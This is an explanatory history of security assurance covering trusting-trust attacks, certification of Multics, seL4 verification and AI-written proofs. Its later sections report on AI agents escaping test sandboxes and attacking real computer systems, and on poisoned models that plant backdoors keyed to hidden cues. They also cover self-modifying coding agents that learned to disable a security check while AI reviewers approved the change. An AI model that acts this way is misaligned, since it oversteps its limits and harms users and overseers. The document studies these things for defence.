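Wheeler knows of at least one practical use of diverse double-compiling by others, on GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a trustworthy starting point for rebuilding a whole operating system. Its developers compiled it on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC and got identical results each time. They later used an unrelated compiler too, though Wheeler found the details sketchy. He considers the added confidence limited, because the three distributions shared many components and versions of GCC have a common origin. A trap door that had been in GCC for long enough could have affected all three builds.

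### Reproducible builds

Checking a binary against its source code is only practical if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code always produces the same binary. When Cox built Thompson's altered compiler twice, the results differed because the compiler had put the name of the source file in the binary. Other builds include the time, the user's name or the build folder. The Reproducible Builds project helps developers remove such differences, and Go's developers have done so for Go itself. But Cox wrote in 2023 that even for open-source systems, "approximately no one" checked whether the published binaries matched the source.

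The xz case shows why it matters which files people compare. According to Cox, the lines that set off the attack were in the package the project distributed but not in its public source repository. Reviewers could have read the whole repository without seeing them.

Reproducible builds alone do not stop a trusting-trust attack. If everyone starts with the same subverted tool, everyone gets the same subverted binary, so comparing the binaries reveals no difference. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a single tool can spread a change. NixOS, like other Linux distributions, needs a small set of ready-made binaries to build its first tools. Malka and colleagues altered one of these, a utility that removes unneeded information from finished programs.

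All the source code stayed clean, but the change spread to every later copy of the utility and to almost every program in a complete graphical installer. Nothing failed to build, and in the experiment the altered programs only printed a message. Malka and colleagues point out that a compiler like Thompson's has to recognise its own source code, so a large enough revision of that code might stop the attack from reproducing. Their utility works on finished binaries, so it does not have this weakness. They did assume that an attacker could replace one of the ready-made binaries, which takes a good deal of access.

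### AI-written code and self-modifying agents

Language models now write much of the code that people used to write, and some researchers have asked whether a model could insert trap doors as Thompson's compiler did. McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, argues that such a model would be harder to detect than a compromised compiler. An expert can analyse a compiler's binary because it follows fixed logic, but nobody can yet read a model's weights in that way. A poisoned model might write exploitable code only when its input contained a cue, such as a particular copyright notice. Testers who didn't know the cue would then be unlikely to find the trap door, which is the problem Karger and Schell described.

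McDanel proposes having several independent models solve the same task. Each model then rates how likely it would have been to write the others' solutions. The rating is the average log probability per token, a token being a word or part of one:

*L*(*c*, *M*) = (1/*n*) Σ log *P*(*w*<sub>k</sub> | *w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w*<sub>k−1</sub>, *M*)

Here *c* is a solution of *n* tokens, *w*<sub>k</sub> is its *k*-th token, and *M* is the model rating it. The user keeps the solution that the other models rate most probable on average.

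McDanel assumes that the models have different origins, so that they don't share a hidden weakness, and that the malicious part is fairly large compared with the whole solution. The second assumption is a serious limitation, because malicious code can be very small. The harmless Multics trap door was only one instruction away from working. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token solution are malicious, and each lowers the log probability by 5, the average falls by only 0.05, which ordinary differences in style could probably hide.

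McDanel reports no experiment, and the comparison is also weaker in principle than Wheeler's. In diverse double-compiling, the two results must match exactly, so any mismatch needs an explanation. Two honest models will usually write different programs for the same task, so a difference between the programs is only weak evidence of tampering.

Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, ran experiments on coding agents that modify themselves. Such an agent attempts benchmark tasks, reviews its results, and edits its own tools or instructions before the next round. They supplied a poisoned benchmark whose tasks the agent could pass only by switching off a security check on web connections. They then gave the evolved agents ordinary tasks that did not require this, and counted how many of 30 solutions switched the check off anyway. They did two separate runs for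 most combinations.

| Agent | Model | After poisoned benchmark | After clean benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 | not reported |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
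| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 (one run) | not reported |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |

The attack succeeded completely in seven of the eleven poisoned runs and failed completely in the other four. With the same model, Sonnet 4.5, it failed in one agent and succeeded in the other two. The attack could work on the Darwin Gödel Machine only after Roesner and Kohno rewrote its original instructions, which discouraged changes aimed at particular tasks. A real attacker who controlled only the benchmark could not have rewritten those instructions.

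The Self-Improving Coding Agent used a committee of three AI reviewers to judge every proposed change as a safeguard, but they let the harmful instruction through. In the runs with Qwen, the reviewers endorsed it as a way to improve the score and raised concerns only about complexity and testing. In the run with Sonnet, the agent called the practice a "security anti-pattern" and proposed a milder version, but the reviewers asked only for simpler guidance, and the original instruction stayed.

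Roesner and Kohno let a poisoned Darwin Gödel Machine evolve further on a clean benchmark, and 28 of its 30 solutions were still vulnerable, much as Thompson's compiler kept its trap door when rebuilt from clean source code. The number was 27 with a general security benchmark and eight with one that explicitly penalised this vulnerability.

In other ways these agents are easier to check than Thompson's compiler. The harmful change is in tools or written instructions that a person can read, and the affected agents switched off the security check on nearly every relevant task, so a routine test would reveal it. Roesner and Kohno also tried to teach agents to write a trap door that returned sensitive data in response to a keyword. This worked far less well because the agents tended to treat the trap door as a quirk of the benchmark rather than a general way to write code.

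## Government certification of operating systems

Few customers could check an operating system for flaws or planted code themselves, so they needed an authority with the source code, skill and time to do it for them. The Ware report had recommended this in 1970. In the 1980s the US government set up such an authority and published its rules, the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover.

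### From break-ins to written criteria

Penetration tests could already stop an approval. In July 1971 the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had tested its DIAOLS system extensively in-house, let teams from the intelligence community attack it. By the time the tests ended in August 1972, the attackers could control the machine from a remote terminal. Van Vleck reports that DIAOLS never received certification to handle several levels of classified information. But a failed attack was only weak evidence that a system was secure, so an authority needed other evidence as well to approve one.

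Until the late 1970s the Defense Department hoped to get secure systems by paying contractors to design or build them. Lipner credits Walker with changing the strategy so that the government would publish criteria and evaluate products that vendors already sold. Nibaldi drew up an early version of the criteria at MITRE, a research contractor, in *Proposed Technical Evaluation Criteria for Trusted Computer Systems* (1979). In January 1981 the department founded a computer security center, which became part of the NSA, with Schell as deputy director. The first public draft of the criteria appeared in May 1982 with a powder-blue cover. According to Schaefer, versions with covers in white and "a sickly shade of olive green" followed before the orange edition of 15 August 1983. The department reissued the text as a mandatory standard in December 1985.

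People who had worked on the penetration studies helped to write these rules. Schell and Schaefer were among the main authors, and Anderson, Weissman and Walker reviewed the text. In the revised edition, the Department of Defense (1985) agreed with Anderson that passing a test could not prove a system secure. Vendors who had added security to an existing system could offer little evidence except test results, so the department confined such systems to the lower classes. The higher classes also required a structure simple enough to analyse.

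### What each class required

The criteria concern the "trusted computing base", which is all the hardware and software that a system's protection depends on. This base can be small in a system built around a security kernel, but in an older design it may include most of the operating system. The classes run from D (lowest) to A1 (highest).

| Class | Main protection | Checks required |
|---|---|---|
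| D | None guaranteed | The system has failed to qualify for a higher class |
| C1 | Users decide who may see their files | Tests that the controls work as documented and that there is no obvious way round them |
| C2 | As C1, with records of each user's actions and no leftover data in reused storage | As C1, plus a search for obvious flaws in the separation of users and the protection of records and passwords |
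| B1 | Classification labels, with rules that users cannot override | Analysis of design documents, source code and object code; removal of flaws, then retesting |
| B2 | Labels on everything users can reach, and a modular structure | As B1, plus a formal model of the security policy, a search for covert storage channels, and tests against a written specification |
| B3 | A trusted computing base kept as simple as possible | As B2, plus a search for timing channels; no design flaws and at most a few correctable implementation flaws |
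| A1 | As B3 | As B3, plus a formal specification, compared with the source code, and formal analysis of covert channels |

The developer carried out some of these checks, including the search for covert channels, and the evaluators reviewed the results. Under the criteria, a channel of more than 100 bits a second was too fast for a secure system, because many terminals ran at about that speed. A channel of less than one bit a second was acceptable in most settings, although one just under that limit could leak a 56-bit encryption key in about a minute.

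The department also set out how much testing the evaluators should do themselves. Team members had to know the flaw hypothesis method or an equivalent.

| Division | Minimum team | Original attempts to get round the controls | Elapsed time | Minimum hands-on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 people | 5 | 1 to 3 months | 20 hours in total |
| B | 3 people | 15 | 2 to 4 months | 30 hours each |
| A | 3 people | 25 | 3 to 6 months | 50 hours each |

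Every class a system could pass, even C1, the lowest, required evaluators to attack the running system, so a design review alone could not earn a rating. The lower classes relied mostly on testing, and the higher classes kept the tests while adding more and more analysis of the design. Evaluators first read the vendor's documents without using the system. This phase ended with a confidential report to the vendor and the center, but no rating.

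The minimum testing for a division B system was only 90 hours, though, with three people working 30 hours each. Some of that time went on rerunning the developer's own tests. The Air Force team had needed 111 hours to find and confirm weaknesses in Multics.

### How Multics was evaluated

The Multics evaluation began in December 1982 and took almost three years, though it should have been easy. Schaefer recalls that class B2 was written with the Pentagon's version of Multics in mind. Olin Sibert, a Multics specialist on the evaluation team, says some effort went into wording the rules so that Multics could pass. Both recollections are in the history that Van Vleck edited.

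The team first compared the system's documentation with the criteria. *A B2 Security Evaluation for Multics* (Pozzo and Margulies, 1984) lists the shortcomings the team found and Honeywell's plans for fixing them. Multics did not record successful accesses to files. Its operators did not have to identify themselves and had almost unlimited powers. The table of users' passwords was in ring 4, where ordinary programs ran. A Trojan horse could imitate the procedure for changing security levels, so that a user typed secrets into a file with the wrong classification. Honeywell also lacked a complete set of functional tests and an analysis of covert channels, and its design documents were inadequate. Without repairs, these problems would have put Multics in class C.

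Honeywell expected to spend 23 man-weeks on better auditing and 27 on functional tests. Pozzo and Margulies thought most of the work was worth doing whether or not Multics got its rating. The evaluators had found all of these shortcomings by reading, which shows that reviewers can be good at noticing what a system lacks.

The team then attacked the system in the first half of 1984. Sibert had been "highly confident that there would be no serious flaws found". He spent a day listing suspected flaws with his colleagues, wrote an attack that evening that got him into ring 0, and demonstrated it the next day. The team eventually found five flaws that each gave control of the whole system. In one, a routine checked whether a number was too low but not whether it was too high.

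The National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report of Honeywell Information Systems Multics MR11.0* (1986) says that the testing team suggested 106 possible flaws, explored 84 and confirmed 70. The team judged three-quarters of the confirmed flaws impossible to exploit in any meaningful way, which leaves 17 or 18. All 70 were implementation errors, mostly simple programming mistakes. Elsewhere the report says that testers found "few flaws", and its account of the testing does not mention that five of the flaws gave full control.

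This supports the Air Force's old hypothesis that the design was sound but the implementation was not. The support is weaker than the count of 70 to zero suggests, because the count leaves out the missing features the team had found by reading. Giving operators almost unlimited power is arguably a design flaw.

The evaluators also kept finding values that a user could change after the system had checked them, the same kind of mistake the Air Force and MIT had found in 1973. Most cases were harmless, but Sibert concluded that ring hardware had not solved the problem and that the software still needed to copy such values before using them. The final report attributes every problem in the 1974 study to the old machine's lack of ring hardware. That cannot be right, because one of those problems was a check lost in a field modification.

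Multics had probably become harder to break into. Sibert estimates that the team spent one to two person-years looking for flaws, whereas the Air Force had found its three software flaws in two hours. But Sibert found his first flaw after about a day, helped by the source code and his long experience of Multics.

Functional testing found about 72 more flaws, again mostly harmless. The evaluators wrote about 145 tests and Honeywell about 385, which together covered every operation that ordinary users could call. Honeywell also identified 47 possible covert channels and dismissed six. Ten of the rest could carry more than 100 bits a second, and Honeywell closed them or slowed them by adding noise.

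Some of the evaluators had close ties to Honeywell. Sibert was still consulting for the company, and Pozzo, who had been Honeywell's contact for its response to the evaluators in 1984, appears in the final report as a member of the evaluation team. Few other people knew Multics well enough to do the job, but an outsider could reasonably have wanted evaluators who were more independent of Honeywell.

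### What the B2 rating meant

Sources date the rating to 1985 or 1986 because they refer to different events. Van Vleck's chronology dates the award to 1 September 1985, although Sibert remembers a certificate in July. The center published its final report on 1 June 1986. In February 1986, Honeywell released repairs that customers had to install to comply fully with B2. If the September date is correct, customers waited about five months after the award for the complete version of the rated system.

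The rating also depended on Honeywell's promise to complete some tests and documents later. Sibert says of the team, "We made a lot of compromises to get the evaluation finished". Honeywell Bull cancelled Multics in June 1986, and according to Sibert the promised work was never done. The criteria also required repaired flaws to be retested, but Sibert does not recall any deliberate retesting and explains that most of the repairs seemed obvious. The final report says only that the team examined the corrections and that the corrections caused no new problems.

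A B2 rating meant, at most, that a system was "relatively resistant to penetration". Schaefer and his senior colleagues had expected more than one attack on a B2 Multics to succeed. B3 allowed only a few implementation flaws. Multics had 70, so it could hardly have met that standard even if Honeywell had restructured it around a kernel.

The rating applied to one release, on listed hardware, set up in the most secure way the manual described. For example, an administrator had to forbid anonymous users and disable the commands that a Trojan horse could imitate. The evaluation left out the network software. The National Computer Security Center also noted that the criteria did not cover denial of service.

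A rating such as B2 did not by itself permit anyone to process secrets on a system. The Department of Defense used the word "certification" only for a separate study of a system at a particular site, with its actual users, data and physical protection. An official then had to accept the remaining risk before the site could process secrets on the system.

### Why the Orange Book died

Vendors and evaluators soon disagreed about what the criteria meant. The 1982 draft had used IBM's RACF, a security add-on, as an example of class C2, but in 1984 RACF received only C1. Lipner recalls that the problem was leftover data in reused storage. An online forum for questions about interpreting the criteria gathered more than 2,500 entries. Schaefer says that some evaluators "revolted" against the expected rating for Multics and went out of their way to find fault with it. Sibert replies that senior staff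 remembered the system as it had been a decade earlier, and that the evaluators were applying the rules as written.

Earl Boebert, who had promoted Multics within Honeywell, blames "criteria creep". As threats grew, evaluators read the same criteria more strictly, so a vendor who applied in 1983 had to spend more than one who had applied in 1981. The center would have kept approving outdated systems if it had frozen its interpretations, but updating them would have made earlier ratings meaningless.

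By the mid-1980s, evaluators also wanted detailed design documents for C2 and B1 systems, although the criteria required little design documentation for them. Vendors hired people to write these documents, but according to Lipner, they were meant to satisfy the evaluators, and programmers did not work from them. Reviewers who read such a document may learn how a product should work without learning how its developers built it.

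Lipner's table shows a total of 76 evaluations from 1984 to 1998, including repeat evaluations of the same products. Of these, 61 were in classes C1 to B1 and only 15 in B2 or above. When the criteria were written, vendors were expected to start low and move up, but few customers wanted the higher classes. Digital Equipment cancelled its A1 system in 1990 because it judged the market too small. In a Navy experiment with military messages, a system that strictly enforced the rules on classification labels proved almost unusable. Commercial customers did not want such rules.

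Lipner reviewed the Orange Book while at Digital and later ran Microsoft's secure development programme, so he writes mainly from a vendor's perspective. He thinks certification did more harm than good overall. He reports that when outsiders began publishing flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. This is evidence against the lower classes, which included most evaluated products. One of these classes, C2, required a search only for obvious flaws. The evidence does not show whether a B3 or A1 system would have done better.

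### Commercial laboratories and the Common Criteria

European countries had meanwhile set up their own schemes, and vendors grew tired of being evaluated twice. In 1999 an international agreement, the Common Criteria, replaced both the Orange Book and the European rules. Government staff and contractors had evaluated products for the Orange Book, but under the Common Criteria the vendor chooses a commercial laboratory to do the evaluation.

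In *How Certification Systems Fail* (2012), Murdoch, Bond and Anderson argue that this gives laboratories a reason to be lenient. They studied bank payment systems, which rely on the Common Criteria and on FIPS-140, a US standard for encryption equipment. Governments license the laboratories and issue certificates based mainly on the laboratories' reports. Murdoch and his co-authors knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, and they heard strict laboratories complain of losing business.

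One case that Murdoch and colleagues describe is the Ingenico i3300, a card terminal advertised as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. Criminals could tap it for customers' PINs with very simple tools. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but no government body had certified the result. The British payments association called such terminals "evaluated" rather than "certified", a distinction that few shopkeepers probably noticed. Murdoch and colleagues could not find out which laboratory had done the evaluation, and were refused a copy of its report.

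Their other main case is IBM's 4758, a device that stores banks' encryption keys. It achieved the highest FIPS-140 level for its resistance to physical tampering, but the evaluation did not cover the software that decided what users could do with the keys. That software failed to keep the two halves of a key tied together, and an insider could use this flaw to extract keys without tampering with the hardware. The evaluators may have been entirely right about the part they examined, but the flaw was outside the evaluation's scope.

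Murdoch and colleagues trace this problem back to the Ware report, which had asked for certification of the design, certification of each installation, and recertification at intervals. The Orange Book, FIPS-140 and the Common Criteria provide only design certification, which in Ware's sense included tests of the product. Banks nevertheless cited certificates in fraud disputes with customers, often without disclosing the reports that would have shown the certificates' limits.

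The argument about laboratories applies less to the Orange Book, because vendors could not choose their evaluators. But the Multics evaluation shows that government staff have incentives of their own. The center needed a successful B2 evaluation to show that its scheme worked, and its senior staff pressed the evaluators to finish.

### Did evaluation improve the products?

Defenders of evaluation can point to what changed in Multics. Honeywell repaired the five critical flaws, recorded more user activity, restricted what operators could do and acquired a large set of tests. It also began a separate security review of every change to the protected parts of the system. Gary Dixon, who carried out these reviews for about two years, recalls no significant security problems in later releases, though he was judging his own work. Van Vleck says the effort replaced "wishful thinking" about security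 with more rigorous analysis.

The case is harder to judge for the industry as a whole. Most major vendors had their operating systems evaluated at C2, and the features that C2 required are now common. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway.

Reading the documents led Honeywell to add missing features to Multics, while attacking the system and reading its code led to the repair of the five critical flaws. The Common Criteria later moved away from detailed examination of designs because its members concluded that this examination brought no benefit. In 2014 the American branch of the scheme limited evaluations of operating systems to tightly specified tests of particular features. Such tests can confirm that a system records logins or labels its files, but they are much less likely to expose a routine that fails only when someone deliberately gives it a number that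 is too high.

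## Machine-checked proof and systems that withstood attack

Anderson's panel had wanted a security kernel small enough to analyse completely. Many researchers hoped to do this by formal verification, a mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that a program meets its specification. A proof can cover every input, including those no tester would think to try. Developers have built only a few systems this way, but these systems are the best evidence that software can withstand a determined attacker.

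### The Multics kernel project

After the Air Force team had broken into Multics, Honeywell, MIT, MITRE and the Air Force began to restructure it around a kernel. MIT worked on making the protected core smaller and simpler without taking any functions away from users. Schroeder (1975), in *Security Kernel Evaluation for Multics*, explained that the proof techniques of the day could not handle an operating system as large as Multics, and that no one person could understand all of it in detail. MIT therefore wanted a kernel that an expert could check by reading it. A formal proof might follow, though perhaps only after the programs were rewritten.

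Schroeder decided what belonged in the kernel by asking which mechanisms served more than one user's computation. If two users depend on the same changeable data, one may be able to influence or spy on the other through it. Code that keeps separate data for each user could move out of the kernel, because a mistake in it can harm only the person running it. Schroeder didn't expect a correct kernel to prevent all harm, since a user could still borrow a malicious program and run it with his own access rights.

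In August 1976 the Air Force Systems Command ordered an end to the Air Force's computer security work, including this project. Karger and Schell say the work had gone well, cost little by military standards, and had supporters in all three services. MacKenzie and Pottinger suggest that Air Force leaders may not have wanted their service to pay for solving a problem the whole Defense Department shared. Nobody rebuilt Multics around a kernel, so no tiger team could test whether a kernel would have stopped its attacks.

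### Proofs that stopped at the design

A proof of security needs an exact definition of security. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE developed the standard one between 1972 and 1976. It has two main rules. Nobody may read data classified above their clearance, and a program that can read classified data may not write to anything with a lower classification. The second rule stops Trojan horses from copying a user's secrets into an unclassified file. Bell and LaPadula proved that a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and every change it allows preserves the rules. Designers could then check each operation separately instead of checking every combination.

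In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary "System Z", which responds to any request by downgrading everything in it to the lowest classification. Everyone can then read everything, yet McLean claimed that Bell and LaPadula's theorem still held for it. Specialists disagreed about whether this refuted their model, but it illustrates the danger of proving that a system meets an incomplete definition of security.

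Proving that code obeyed the rules was much harder than stating them. In 1973 the research institute SRI began work on PSOS, a "provably secure operating system" with a 400-page formal specification. Seven years later its designers suggested that the initials might stand for "potentially secure operating system". A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, verified 35 to 40 per cent of a kernel for Unix and never finished. Judging by one project that did succeed, a network program of just over 4,000 lines, a highly trained specialist could verify two to six lines of code a day. At that rate, a kernel of 10,000 lines would take one person between eight and 23 years.

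The Defense Department therefore required developers to prove only that a system's formal specification agreed with its security model, and not to prove the code itself, even for class A1, the highest in the Orange Book. Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who had built one of the leading theorem provers, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof" because the running program might not match the design. Peter Neumann of SRI replied that proofs about code were worthless if the specification was wrong, and that vendors changed their products too fast for anyone to prove everything.

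Experience gave both sides some support. On SDC's early projects, the programmers finished before the specification writers, who then derived the specification from the code, so a proof about it could not have guided the design. Honeywell's LOCK project had better results. Records from 1987 to 1992 show that the formal work required for A1 added about 58 per cent to the cost of developing its security-critical software. That work, which included comparing the specification with the code, found 68 per cent of the security flaws detected in the critical mechanisms, though the total number of flaws is unknown.

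### The VAX security kernel and GEMSOS

Digital Equipment's VAX security kernel was a virtual machine monitor, like IBM's VM/370, but its designers aimed for class A1 from the start. They developed it on a machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, with no connection to the company's network, to keep anyone from planting a trap door. By late 1989 customers were testing it. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote its developers as calling the field test "highly successful" and the kernel "capable of receiving an A1 rating".

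But the kernel had grown to almost 50,000 executable statements, and the developers never completed its formal top-level specification, which would have run to more than 12,000 lines. Digital then cancelled the product before it received a rating, so it never had to withstand the attacks that an A1 evaluation required. A customer trial can show that people can work on a system, but it is little evidence of how the system would withstand a tiger team.

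GEMSOS, a kernel that Schell helped design for Intel x86 processors after leaving the government, got further and earned an A1 rating. It divided memory into protected segments using a processor feature that most other operating systems ignored. SDC built GEMSOS into BLACKER, a set of devices that protected the Defense Data Network. BLACKER received its own A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation.

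The rules for A1 required at least 150 hours of hands-on testing by the evaluators, far less time than a foreign intelligence service could put into an attack. The proof for BLACKER also left out its encryption functions, because SDC thought proving them as well was beyond the state of the art.

Karger and Schell cite the VAX kernel, which Karger helped build, and GEMSOS, which Schell helped build, as evidence that the approach of the 1970s worked. They say that both systems were successfully built and used, but don't report how either fared under attack. Such systems had few customers, so attackers had little reason to target them. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to achieve A1, sold fewer than 30 copies in its original version.

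### The seL4 proof

In 2009 a team at the Australian research centre NICTA completed the proof that the 1970s projects had hoped for. The proof covered seL4, a microkernel, meaning a kernel that provides only basic services such as dividing up memory, switching between programs and passing messages. File systems, network software and most device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. A program can use an object only if it holds a "capability", an unforgeable token that names the object and the permitted kinds of access.

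The team wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do, a more detailed one of how it should do it, and the kernel itself in the language C. They then proved that each version does only what the version above it allows. If *B*(*X*) stands for all the possible behaviours of *X*, the result is

*B*(C code) ⊆ *B*(detailed specification) ⊆ *B*(abstract specification)

Any property that holds for every behaviour the abstract specification allows, such as "the kernel never crashes", therefore holds for the code too. A program called a proof checker confirmed every step of the proof.

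*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the usual figures for verifying seL4, which are 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. That is about two lines of code per person per working day, no faster than specialists had managed in the early 1980s. The comparison is a little unfair because nearly half the time went into general tools that others could reuse. The main change was the smaller target, since seL4 was less than a fifth the size of the VAX kernel.

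Students and other developers had found 16 defects in the kernel's code while working with it. Verification then found another 144. None of these came from a flawed algorithm, because the team had already removed such errors while proving the detailed specification. A review of the finished design could therefore have missed them all.

By 2013 the team had also proved that seL4 stops programs from changing or reading data without the necessary rights. For one type of processor, they had checked the compiled code against the C, so the result no longer depended on trusting the compiler. Several assumptions remain:

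- The hardware behaves as the proof's model of it does.
- The code that starts the machine and a few hundred lines of assembly language are correct.
- Devices cannot write directly into the kernel's memory.
- The builder of the system has given each program only the capabilities it should have, and uses a configuration that the proof covers.

seL4's confidentiality proof covers storage channels but not timing channels or programs outside the kernel. If a builder gives an untrusted program access to a secret file, seL4 will correctly let that program read it.

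### An attack on an unmanned helicopter

Vehicle makers had also become interested in this kind of separation. In some versions of the Boeing 777, the passengers' entertainment units were physically connected to flight-critical computers. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, the developers used tiger teams to check the barriers between different parts of the flight control software.

From 2012 the US defence research agency, by then called DARPA, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to build vehicles that would resist such attacks. One was Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that could fly without a pilot. Engineers put seL4 on its mission computer and confined untrusted software, including a copy of Linux, to separate partitions.

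In the summer of 2015 a red team, the newer name for a tiger team, attacked the helicopter. The team had six weeks and started with control of one partition, but could not get out of it or disrupt the flight. Kathleen Fisher, who founded the programme, said that attackers could easily have taken over the helicopter before the engineers' changes.

The HACMS team started in much the same position as the team that attacked VM/370 in the 1970s, with control of software inside one compartment. The VM/370 team soon gained full control of the machine, but the HACMS team failed to break out of its compartment in six weeks.

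That is good evidence that the 1970s view, that any system would fall to a capable team, now has exceptions. It doesn't show how much the proof contributed, because the engineers had also rewritten flight software in languages that rule out many common errors and reduced the number of ways the parts could communicate. Little Bird's tasks were also much narrower than those of a time-sharing system. Still, this failed attack is stronger evidence than most, because a proof covered the most important barrier and the attack tested parts that the proof left out.

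### Flaws below the proof

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two kinds of flaw in the processors of most computers then in use. Both arise because a processor saves time by predicting which instructions it will need next and starting on them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work can leave traces in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. A program can detect these traces by timing later operations, and infer from them data it isn't allowed to read.

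Meltdown, which mainly affected Intel processors, let a user's program read the operating system's memory. The processor checked the program's permission and blocked the access, but only after it had begun calculating with the forbidden data. Spectre let an attacker influence the processor's guesses about which instructions would run next, so that another program exposed its own secrets in the cache.

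A proof about a kernel's code would not have revealed either flaw. The seL4 proof's hardware model describes what instructions do to memory and registers, but omits instructions that the processor executes speculatively and later discards. The theorem remained true of the model, but a real processor could leak data in a way the model did not represent. The TENEX password leak had posed the same difficulty in the 1970s.

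Meltdown was easier to repair than Spectre. Operating systems stopped keeping most of their own memory within reach of running user programs, which slowed some work. seL4's developers added a similar defence to their x86 version, and Intel changed the design of later processors. Spectre required changes to compilers, processors' internal instructions, and individual pieces of vulnerable code. But in 2022 researchers in Zurich published Retbleed, an attack that defeated one of the standard Spectre defences on several families of processors.

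The seL4 researchers have since worked on "time protection", in which the kernel divides the cache between programs and clears other shared parts of the processor when it switches between them. By 2023 they had published a formal account of how an operating system could use this to block timing channels. Time protection works only if the hardware lets the kernel divide or clear everything programs share, and many processors do not. Software can also make clocks less precise. The VAX kernel's designers did this to slow timing channels, and browser makers did it again after Spectre, but it usually reduces a leak without closing it.

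### Proofs written by AI

Verifying seL4 took 20 person-years, and for years that much work was a good reason not to verify ordinary software. Language models have reduced the work required. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that they are unusually well suited to writing proofs because their mistakes do little harm. A small proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model tries again. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early stage when Anthropic's Claude could complete many complex steps alone but still needed an expert to direct the work as its "project manager".

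In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced proofs for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the proofs' total length at 900 times that of the seL4 proof, while Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) puts it at a billion lines. Length is a poor measure of how much Claude proved, since one proof can be far wordier than another.

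The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs. Each library has small test programs, which Claude turned into proofs covering 239 entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs establish, as ordinary testing cannot, that the program will finish normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own internal checks.

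The guarantee is much narrower than the one for seL4, which covers everything the kernel is supposed to do. A library can finish normally and still give a wrong answer. The TENEX system call that let users delete other people's files would have passed such a test because it did not crash. The proofs also cover only what the 239 test programs do with the libraries. They rely on a simplified model of Linux and of RISC-V, a processor family much less common in servers than x86.

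Others are working on that last limit. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented what he believes is the first published machine-checked proof to cover a complete 64-bit x86 program running on Linux. His team also combined AI models with expert guidance. They verified the compiled program, so a compiler bug could not undermine the result. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends using AI tools to verify widely used programs of up to 200,000 lines, more than 20 times the size of seL4, and describes this as a less risky investment than larger projects.

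As proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case in which an Anthropic engineer had an AI model translate the company's software for building agents into formal language, which led to 16 sets of repairs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but point out that a checked proof establishes only that a model of the program meets a particular specification. If an AI system writes the model, the specification and the proof, the checker can confirm that the three are consistent with each other, but a person still has to judge whether the specification rules out the behaviour that matters. McLean raised the same question about System Z.

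## AI sandboxes: the grounds given for trust and the incidents of 2026

Someone who wants others to trust an AI sandbox could publish its design, ask outsiders to review it, have a team attack it, prove something about its code, or monitor the agents inside it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, the testing firm Irregular and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each had to explain why AI agents in their tests had attacked real computer systems. Their explanations also reveal much about why they had trusted the test environments.

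### What the testers had relied on

All four organisations were measuring how well AI models can hack. They ran the models without the safeguards that customers' versions have, to find out the most the models could do. Anthropic later wrote that this is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

OpenAI described its sandbox design in detail in August 2026, after the sandbox had failed. Each agent worked in a container, a walled-off software environment with a command line, a browser and other tools. Separate controls limited what the container could reach over the network. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from Artifactory, a package store it ran internally, rather than from public sites.

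METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's written case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. METR agreed with the conclusion but did not think the document was enough on its own. It found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments, and it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. The review assessed the model's likely behaviour, not a sandbox.

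Developers and researchers have also had models attack sandboxes. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to try to get out of a restricted environment, and it succeeded. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (March 2026), a study for AISI, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues found that language models could identify and exploit weaknesses the researchers had added to a common kind of sandbox.

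None of the four organisations mentions a formal proof in its account of what went wrong. They monitored their tests, but often in ways that would reveal trouble only later. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company watched some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) after the tests finished.

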